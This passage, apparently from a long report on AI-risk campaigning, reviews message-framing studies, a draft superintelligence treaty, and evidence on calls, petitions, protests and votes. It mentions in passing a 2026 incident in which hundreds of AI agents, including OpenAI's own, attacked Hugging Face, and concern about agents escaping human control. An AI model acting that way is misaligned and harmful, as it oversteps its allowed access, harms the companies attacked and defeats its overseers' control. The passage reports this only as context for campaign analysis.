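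The draft treaty includes strict measures that readers might not expect from the word "treaty". It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so the hardware limit leaves a very wide margin. The treaty would also ban some research, including teaching and publishing it, and might have inspectors track where former AI researchers live and work. As a last resort, countries could use military force to destroy AI hardware, even in a country that never signed.

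The drafters say they aren't policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a fuller proposal, aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed proper safeguards. But someone deciding whether to march sees only a call for an international ban, with no mention that the treaty could restrict research and permit force. A campaign page can leave out the chip threshold, but it needs to state these terms, because some people who would pledge to march for a treaty would not march for one that includes them.

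## Which messages lead people to act?

Most Americans already think AI needs more regulation. In October 2026, 66% wanted more and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Campaigns therefore mainly need to get people who already support regulation to sign, phone, march or vote, which is much harder than persuading people that regulation is a good idea.

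### Agreeing without caring very much

In May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In November, exit pollsters asked midterm voters to pick their most important issue from a list. CBS News (2026) reports that the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Among people who voted Republican, immigration came second.

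These results don't conflict. Suppose a voter rates the urgency of the economy at 10 out of 10, health care at 9 and AI at 8. She would be among Fox's 77%, but the exit poll would count her as an economy voter and wouldn't record her concern about AI. The first question measures her opinion of AI regulation, and the second measures its salience. An exit poll can also understate an issue because voters can only choose from the issues listed.

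Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though they still rank it below inflation and the economy. AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's regular survey of fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process came third, and fear of it hurting the economy seventh. Democrats and Republicans differ more in strong concern about AI than in support for regulating it. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

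When the public doesn't care much about an issue, politicians have little reason to act on what people tell pollsters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on such issues. It also draws on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, Trippenbach's employer, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

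Some people care a lot and still do nothing, because they can't see what would help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries that self-driving trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He would need to hear about something he could do that might work. A more alarming message would probably not help, because he is already alarmed.

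### Eleven arguments in Britain

Framing is the choice of which harm or reason a message puts first. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to learn which framing of AI's harms would get people to act. Its director's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, describes a "mobilization gap", in which many people are concerned about AI but few take part in campaigns. The researchers planned to show different groups different arguments, then compare what people said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

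The lab ran the trial with 3,467 British adults and reported it in March 2026. It tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance, AI-enabled warfare, harm to relationships and human extinction. It assigned the arguments at random. It also registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored highest at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and extinction scored lowest at 14. In an article for Truthout, the lab writes that job loss is the harm people mention most often unprompted, so asking people what worries them is a poor way to find out what will lead them to act.

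An index like this can make small differences look large, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, average willingness to act was 3 among people who read nothing, 3.05 among those who read the extinction argument, and 3.35 among those who read the environmental argument. If the largest rise counts as 100, the extinction argument scores 14 and the environmental argument scores 100, although their average ratings differ by only 0.3 points.

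Eleven equal groups would have about 315 people each. If around a quarter of people signed a petition, the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The order in the middle of the ranking is therefore less reliable than the gap between the top and the bottom.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, since people often don't do what they say they will. But signing is easy, especially for someone who has just read about the harms of AI and has the petition in front of them. The figure also covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument led to the most signatures, or how many people would have signed without reading any of them. The Manifund proposal itself warned that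 messages that work in a controlled setting may not work in a real campaign.

### Anger and fear

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the British trial, while fear and anxiety did not predict it. People were also more willing to act when a harm felt close to them or they were concerned for others. The lab could assign arguments at random but not feelings, so these associations are weaker evidence than the ranking. For example, people who like campaigning may get angry more easily.

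Climate researchers have found a similar pattern. In a survey of 2,000 adults described in The Swaddle's *Anger About Climate Change Is Actually Productive, Says Research*, anger was the best predictor of activism. Each two steps up the anger scale went with one step up the activism scale. Fear and guilt were better predictors of support for climate policies. If people respond to AI in a similar way, a frightening message could lead more of them to tell pollsters they want regulation without getting many more to attend a meeting. That would fit the AI polls rather well, though neither study shows that changing someone's emotions changes what they do.

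Anger may also help explain why the environmental argument did so well. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. A data centre has an owner, a planning application and a local official who can refuse it, as the lab points out in Truthout. Angry residents therefore know whom to write to. Extinction has plausible culprits too, but there is no local hearing where people can object to it.

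### Choosing between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 people in the United States. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk, which includes human extinction, did worst in every demographic group.

Researchers used forced choice, in which participants have to pick between several messages. They repeat this with different combinations and count how often each message is chosen. This prevents participants from calling everything important, as they can when asked whether AI regulation is urgent. But the method measures which messages people prefer, and they may not act on any of them.

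The message that most people choose in a test may not be the one that leads the most people to act. Suppose 100 people must choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction, even if they find both boring, and 60 choose jobs. The jobs message might still get only one of the 100 to come to a meeting, while the extinction message might get three.

The messages people say they prefer may not be the ones that work best on them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment, conducted with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People said they preferred to be invited politely to climate events, but urgent instructions did better when the researchers ran the messages as real advertisements.

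Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but asking people to choose between themes can't show which is right.

The British trial gives some reason to doubt that extinction messages fail mainly because people avoid thinking about death. Reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. War also involves death, but most people can picture how it kills. Perhaps extinction messages fail largely because they leave out how extinction would happen. If so, a better explanation could help.

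Trippenbach and colleagues raise a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. This fits the idea that people need a mechanism they can recognise, and suggests that the right incident could make a warning about AI more believable.

They also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them and the rest of the AI safety community to act, and conclude that this community is unusual. They may well be right that most people respond differently, but a campaign group that needs a few thousand committed members can look for people who are moved by such warnings.

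### Why jobs did better in America

| | Social Change Lab | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Britain | United States |
| Published | March 2026 | November 2025 |
| Participants | 3,467 | 1,063 |
| Material | 11 arguments | 18 messages on six themes |
| Method | Read an argument, then measure willingness to act | Choose between messages |
| Best result | Environmental damage | Jobs and children |
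| Jobs | 58 out of 100 | At or near the top |
| Extinction | Last | Last |

British people seem worried about AI causing unemployment, so a lack of concern doesn't seem to explain the disagreement about jobs. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London survey in which 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and seven in ten workers worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses.

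I think a difference in method is a better explanation. Someone choosing between messages can pick the one that matches a worry they already have, and job loss is a very common one. To act, they also have to think that acting would help, and it is hard to see what would stop thousands of separate employers from using AI.

The choice of themes also matters, because a message's rank depends on which others it is tested against. Jobs can rank first among six themes and only in the middle among 11, even if nobody's opinion changes. The British trial had no separate argument about children, one of the two strongest American themes. Its closest argument was about relationships, but a parent might react very differently to a chatbot befriending their child. Testing the same messages with both methods in both countries would show how much each difference matters.

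The studies agree about extinction despite using different methods, so that result is more convincing than either ranking alone. A campaigner who wants as many people as possible to act should probably start with a message other than extinction.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Some critics also object that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with over 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, and published the results in April 2025. According to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi works, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

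Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes these findings as a challenge to the idea that doomsday messages distract from urgent issues.

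The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry. But they measured what individuals felt after reading a few headlines, and newsrooms and parliaments could also be distracted. Front-page space is limited, and a legislature that spends time on a superintelligence bill has less left for biased hiring software. People who become more worried about extinction also won't necessarily do anything about it.

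### The case for mentioning extinction anyway

Soares's argument for being honest about extinction holds no matter how badly the subject does in message tests. Another reason to mention extinction is that different worries lead to different policies, and a company can address one worry without addressing another. In Uruguay, campaigners objected that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google made the project smaller and agreed not to cool it with water, and the project went ahead. This helped a country short of water, but it didn't change how anyone trains or tests frontier models. Anyone who wants an international limit on superintelligence will eventually have to explain why one is necessary.

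Extinction warnings have also done better with legislators than with the public, and ControlAI has used them to win the support of over 100 British parliamentarians. A politician in a private meeting can ask how AI could kill everybody and get an answer, unlike someone glancing at a leaflet. Lobbying also requires persuading a small number of people thoroughly, so a message that does badly on average can still suit it.

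People may respond better when they get more than a slogan. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, though only 21% were "much more concerned", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were also judging their own change of mind immediately after reading, when many could probably guess what the researcher hoped to hear.

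People who find the danger believable may still not want the strictest remedy. In September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. They wanted AI to slow down, which is closer to pacing development than to banning it, although someone could support ordinary AI and oppose superintelligence without contradiction.

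### Do local worries carry over to frontier AI?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will draw more public attention to AI, and that this will create demand for measures against the larger risks. There is some precedent in Britain, where a father's campaign after his daughter's death helped turn concern about harmful posts into the Online Safety Act, which places broad duties on online platforms. But concern about one AI harm won't necessarily spread to another in the same way.

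The most direct evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The firm read scripts about AI to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in the United States. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt.

In late July, the script started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make those risks credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Raising jobs first was therefore not enough to make people take catastrophe seriously.

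Participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch and tighter controls on chip exports. A campaign may therefore not need everyone to share the same fear. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. A campaign would therefore benefit from naming a specific rule and explaining who would enforce it.

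People only expressed this support in a discussion, though. A person who supports testing because of deepfakes might lose interest once a company fixes them. Campaigners who rely on local worries would need to check whether their supporters also take part in the less local parts of the programme.

### Did the summer of 2026 change the answer?

The two message rankings and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments predate the attack on Hugging Face. Writers then mostly had to describe experiments or imagined futures to show AI agents getting out of control. Now they can describe hundreds of agents attacking a real company, which should be easier to believe.

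Engagious made roughly this change in August, replacing the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Participants who would have dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering now found them plausible, and many were horrified by the attack. They also started comparing it to science fiction films, a comparison the new script openly encouraged.

The improvement may not all have come from the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, because people who used AI didn't think this was true of them. The second round of groups may also have been easier to persuade, and the firm measured people's reactions, not what they did after going home. So the extinction argument would probably do better today than in March, but it is much less clear that it would be more effective than an argument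 about a data centre planned nearby.

Polls since the summer show little sign of a complete change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many think it should prioritise protecting workers. In Navigator Research's polls, support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, a modest rise that could have many causes. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* predicts that further incidents will produce sudden jumps in concern and salience.

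Most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack before their focus group, even though the August groups met about a month after it, so campaigners can't assume people have followed the news. A repeat of the British trial could include an argument that starts with the attack. The researchers could then check a month later whether anyone who read it had gone to a meeting or contacted a politician.

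## Does political action by ordinary people change AI policy?

A good message can get someone to phone a politician, but the call reduces risk only if it changes what the politician does. Political scientists have tested the effects of calls and emails with randomised experiments, and those of protests with less certain methods. For AI campaigns, the evidence mostly shows only the order of events. This makes it hard to learn from 2026, when the campaigns grew while AI agents were breaking into companies, since either could explain why a politician suddenly wanted a law.

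### Calls and letters

A representative can't have a firm view on every bill, and she usually doesn't know what her constituents think about the obscure ones. A call draws her attention to a bill and shows her that someone cares enough to spend ten minutes on it.

In a 2015 survey of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, more than nine in ten said that a visit or an individually written email from a constituent would have at least some influence on an undecided member. Only about half said the same of identical form emails. These answers are useful to someone deciding whether to write their own message or copy one, but they are weaker evidence that either changes votes, because staff have good reasons to say that Congress listens and may not know what changed a member's mind.

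Experiments avoid this problem. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole ran one in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law against bullying in schools (Bergan 2015). They randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would tell their legislator to support it, and immediately connected those who agreed. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Without random assignment, this difference would be weak evidence that the calls changed votes, since campaigners often phone the legislators most likely to agree with them.

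Legislators with a target of 65 calls responded no more than those with a target of 22. If that holds elsewhere, a campaign with 660 callers would do better to make 22 calls to each of 30 legislators than 66 calls to each of 10. If the calls make each legislator 12 percentage points more likely to vote the campaign's way, the first plan gains 3.6 votes on average and the second gains 1.2. The effect didn't seem to depend on a legislator's party or on how safe their seat was, but Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

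An earlier experiment by Bergan, using emails to New Hampshire legislators about a smoking ban, found a larger effect of about 20 points. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review for people deciding how to spend their time, found only these two randomised trials. It concludes that all the evidence suggests that messages work, but none of it is strong.

These results may not fully apply to AI. Bergan points out that bullying was a quiet issue on which the parties hadn't taken clear positions, and expects calls to matter less on famous, polarising ones. Superintelligence was a very quiet issue in 2024, but by the end of 2026 many American legislators had heard of it and some had already chosen a side. The Michigan experiment is probably still a good guide to calls about a technical amendment to a state law, but probably not to calls about a nationally famous ban. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting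 your legislator?*, advises people who write to their legislators to cite sources.

### ControlAI in Britain

The best-documented AI case is ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments. The campaign started with no parliamentary contacts. Sixteen months later, by May 5, 2026, it had persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign a statement on the risk of extinction, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. The writers declare this conflict of interest, and much of their data comes from ControlAI.

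ControlAI clearly caused the signatures. It wrote the statement, and about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting with its staff. But it won them mostly through professional lobbying. ControlAI tells visitors to *Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because they have received thousands of messages from the public. By lgonza's account that part is small, since over 10,000 emails from British subscribers won roughly five to ten signatures.

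Whether five to ten signatures is a poor return on 10,000 emails depends on how long the emails took. About three ControlAI staff worked on Parliament for sixteen months, or some 6,700 hours, which is nearly 60 hours per signature. If each email took a minute with ControlAI's online tool, all 10,000 took about 170 hours, or 17 to 33 hours per signature. Copied emails may therefore have taken less time per signature than briefings. If people had spent half an hour on each email, each signature would have taken 500 to 1,000 hours, so personal letters would need to work far better than these emails did to be worth the time.

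Signing a statement also achieves far less than passing a law. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than the ban ControlAI wants, and the statement's supporters have other aims too. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

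When ControlAI's supporters have asked for specific powers, the government has refused. In March 2026 Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs supported it, but the government didn't (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prohibit superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

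The same letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. In late November he promised something similar. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that controlling AI will be the main goal of the presidency, and that Burnham wants countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. The campaign may not deserve credit for this, because 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and the guardrails he proposes don't include a ban.

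Other events could also explain the change. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the British and American bills with growing fear of AI systems escaping human control. Even Miotti, ControlAI's head, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, woke lawmakers around the world to the danger. ControlAI's groundwork probably made it easier for politicians to react, because some already knew the argument and a draft bill was ready. The campaign came before Burnham's decision, but nobody has shown that it caused the decision.

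Mass letter-writing can lead to a law. lgonza compares ControlAI with the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, begun in 2005, in which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs about climate change. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. However, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and the campaign had over 120 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

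### Petitions

A petition can show that many people want something, attract reporters, and give organisers a list of supporters to contact again. The British government responds in writing to petitions on Parliament's website that get 10,000 signatures, and those that get 100,000 become eligible for debate. Petitions on Change.org, the largest private petition site, don't oblige anyone to act, however many people sign.

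AI tools can now write a petition in seconds, which should help people who struggle to put a case into words. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1.5 million Change.org petitions.

In 2023 Change.org gave petition writers in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool ten weeks before it gave the tool to Australians. The researchers compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. If, for example, the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by six points in those three countries and by one point in Australia, the estimated effect of the tool would be a five-point fall, because the other point would have been lost anyway.

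The actual estimate was close to that. About 28% of petitions reach ten signatures, and access to the tool lowered that share by 4.65 percentage points. The share that received a comment within a month fell by 1.11 points, which could be chance. Yet people who rated samples found the newer petitions better written and more persuasive. The typical petition grew by about half, from 110 words, and its vocabulary became more varied, though petitions also became more similar to one another.

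Corpus and colleagues could see who had access to the tool but could not reliably tell who used it. They estimate that it was used for a little over half of the petitions with access. If the whole effect came from those petitions, using the tool lowered their chance of reaching ten signatures by up to nine percentage points.

They suggest that AI-written petitions may lack local detail, that readers may distrust them, or that people who haven't written their own petition may not bother to promote it. The last explanation seems the most promising, because polished writing doesn't help much if nobody shares the petition. Isabel Corpus told the Italian news agency AGI that people usually come to a petition because someone they trust shared it, not because they happen to be browsing Change.org.

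AI tools can also insert false claims into petitions. The Transparency Project, a British legal education charity, learned of the problem when a petition writer checked a survey that the AI had attributed to the charity. Change.org is nevertheless investing about $100 million in AI (Primack, 2026, *Change.org leans into AI with $100 million investment*).

AI campaigns that offer to draft their supporters' letters can learn from the study, although a letter to one official isn't a petition. The study doesn't show whether petitions change policy. Petition writers declared victory on only 1.38% of the petitions, and a few of those had no signatures, so the declared victories are hard to interpret.

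### Protest

Protesters hope to get an issue into the news, show politicians that some voters feel strongly about it, and recruit people who will keep campaigning. It is hard to measure whether protests achieve any of this, because large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters.

One of the best studies of protest, *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013), uses rainfall to estimate the effect of the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009. The conservative movement held these rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. The study compares places where rain had been equally likely that day. Where it stayed dry, more people attended, and Republicans did better in the next year's midterms, by roughly 7 to 14 votes for each extra protester. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to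 have worked mainly by recruiting activists who were still active at the election.

AI protests are much smaller. In February 2026 PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug, which wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. About 300 people attended at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer attracted a few dozen.

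The organisers can take credit for this growth, because they brought in illustrators worried about their work and people opposed to data centres, as well as PauseAI's usual supporters. Transformer's reporter found that protesters hadn't been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which suggests that the march reached well beyond people who work on AI policy.

There is no comparable reason to credit the march with a change in policy. OpenAI did pause some training in September, but that was seven months later and soon after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. PauseAI's further growth in autumn 2026 is also hard to credit to the march, because the attack probably recruited people too. If the Tea Party is a good guide, the most useful result of a 300-person march would be the number of people still campaigning a year later.

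### Elections and local votes

Voting changes policy by changing who makes it, and sometimes by persuading officeholders that they could lose their seats over an issue. One person's vote rarely decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She had already helped introduce the House version of Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban in late September, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports,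 so the election didn't change her position. Voters gave her party more power mostly for reasons other than AI, since exit polls showed the economy was their top concern. Stricter AI laws may follow as a by-product, but both versions of the ban were still in committee after the election.

Local votes are the clearest case of ordinary people causing a result, because the vote itself makes the decision. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres that November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. A single vote is also much more likely to decide the result in a small place. Suppose 5,000 people vote on a data centre, and the share in favour is equally likely to be anything between 40% and 60%. There are then about 1,000 possible totals, only one of which is a tie, so a voter has about a 1 in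 1,000 chance of deciding the result.

City councils can act without a public vote, as Seattle's did with its moratorium on data centres. Pressure from residents is a plausible cause of such decisions, because a council needs a good reason to turn away a large taxpayer. But councils also have their own worries about the electricity supply, so a campaign that came before a moratorium didn't necessarily cause it.

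These votes affect frontier AI less than their number suggests. Landes writes that people were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and a company that loses one site can build somewhere else. The White House has responded to the anger with a pledge on electricity costs for companies to sign. This is decent evidence that politicians notice local campaigns, though they tend to address only the complaint people made, as Google did in Uruguay.

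### What is an hour worth?

Whether a letter is worth writing depends on the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by how much the decision matters. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it takes 2.2 million messages to change the outcome of one vote in the US Congress, which would give each message a 1 in 2.2 million chance of changing it. This estimate extrapolates a long way from limited evidence about state legislatures, so it is best used here as the optimistic case. In the pessimistic case, messages about AI are 100 times less effective because the issue is better known and more partisan.

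The value of the law is even less certain. Suppose it would prevent between $1 billion (about $3 per American) and $100 billion in harm.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one letter tips the vote | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Value of the law | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected value of the letter | $4.50 | $450 | $45,000 |
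| Hours spent | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Expected value per hour | about $2 | about $450 | about $91,000 |

The highest figure is 40,000 times the lowest, so none of them is reliable enough to quote as the value of a letter. The table is more useful for showing how the answer depends on what a person expects AI legislation to achieve. Someone who thinks it could prevent a catastrophe will find writing worthwhile even if it almost never works, while a person who expects the law to do a little good could reasonably spend the evening on something else.

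The values in the table also apply only if Congress votes on the bill. If the chance of a vote is one in ten, each value falls to a tenth. The law might also be a mistake. If it has a 60% chance of doing the expected good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, only a fifth of the value remains (0.6 − 0.4). An hour spent finding out which bill is best could be worth more than several letters about the wrong one.

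The same method gives a higher value per message for state politics. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that 17,000 messages are needed in Michigan. A law worth $3 to each of the state's 10 million people would be worth $30 million, or about $1,800 per message. Under the same optimistic assumptions, a federal law worth $3 to each American would be worth about $450 per message. State AI laws also bind companies whose products people use everywhere.

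### Do politicians listen to the public at all?

A well-known study suggests that ordinary people mostly don't change policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. It compared the views of middle-income people, the views of the affluent, and the positions of interest groups with whether the government adopted each change within four years. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect after controlling for the other two.

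Middle-income Americans often get what they want, even if they have no influence "of their own", because affluent Americans usually want the same things. Gilens and Page's method can separate the two groups' influence only where their opinions differ. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method greatly underestimates the middle-income group's influence.

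These are good reasons not to call the United States an oligarchy based on this one study, but they don't show that a popular policy will soon become law. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time. Congress could therefore do nothing for years even when polls find that four in five Americans want AI safety rules.

The study also measured opinions rather than actions. Someone who phones every month with a dozen neighbours is closer to a very small interest group, and Gilens and Page found that organised groups do have influence.

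Many political scientists think public opinion influences policy more when an issue is salient, because politicians then expect voters to notice what they do. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state policies on 39 issues with what majorities in each state wanted. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but it followed opinion more closely on salient issues.

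This can be true even if Bergan is right that calls work best on quiet issues. On a quiet issue, 22 callers may be the only voters a legislator hears from. Once everyone is paying attention, she already knows what the majority wants, so another 22 calls add little, but ignoring the majority becomes dangerous. AI seems to be in between, more prominent than in 2024 but still much less so than the economy.

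Companies have the advantage while an issue gets little public attention. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a bit unfair, because ControlAI concentrated on politicians outside the government and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. Even so, by the time a member of the public writes to a minister to complain, the minister has probably already heard from the industry.

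### Becoming one party's cause

Attention can also make an issue partisan. Progressives are leading the push for a superintelligence ban in the United States, and Sanders wants candidates to campaign on it (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). That could win support among Democrats, who are already more worried about AI than Republicans are. It could also lead Republicans to oppose the ban because of who proposed it, and a law that only one party supports may not survive the next election.

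The division isn't complete yet. Miotti points out that people as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, signed an October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition. The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, and ControlAI's British supporters come from several parties.

There are practical reasons to keep AI policy bipartisan. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group that recruits only Conservative MPs, had over 130 of them at its peak and 49 after the party lost the 2024 election, according to lgonza. But a campaign that waits for both parties may have to accept a much weaker law, and someone who thinks superintelligence is only a few years away might reasonably prefer a strong bill from one party. However, President Trump could veto a bill that only Democrats support, and they would need many Republican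 votes to override him.

### Violence

In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Campaigners for stricter limits on AI condemned the attack. They had both moral and practical reasons, because a movement that warns of human extinction has to expect someone to conclude that anything is justified to prevent it.

That conclusion is wrong even for someone certain about the danger. OpenAI would continue without Altman, and so would its rivals. Attacks also give companies a good reason to become more secretive and politicians a reason to avoid meeting campaigners. Some proposals for a treaty on superintelligence would let governments use force as a last resort, but this would not permit private violence, just as police enforcement of other laws does not.

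Research on earlier movements suggests that violence can help a movement's opponents. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Peaceful protests drew sympathetic coverage of civil rights and raised the Democratic vote nearby by around two percentage points. When protesters started violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and order. Wasow estimates that the violent protests of 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide that year's presidential election. One attack on a house is very different from a wave of riots, and voters may not blame a whole movement for it. They are more likely to do so if the movement's leaders hesitate to condemn the attacker or allow supporters to praise the attack.

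## What can people do as workers, donors and users?

Most people will never lobby a politician, but they can respond to AI risk through their jobs, savings, families and choice of products. Some choices mainly protect the person who makes them, such as stopping a chatbot from training on their conversations. Others protect people close to them, such as limiting their children's use of chatbots at home. A few, such as taking a job testing frontier models, could protect everyone. Narrower protection is usually easier to check. A family that agrees on a code word will know if it stopped a scam, but a tester may never find out whether her work prevented a disaster.

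### Moving into AI safety or policy

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used to hedge when people asked whether they should switch to working on AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, she says she will no longer hedge. She thinks AI companies could hand most AI development to their own models and pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, so 2027 may be the last year when most people can make a difference.

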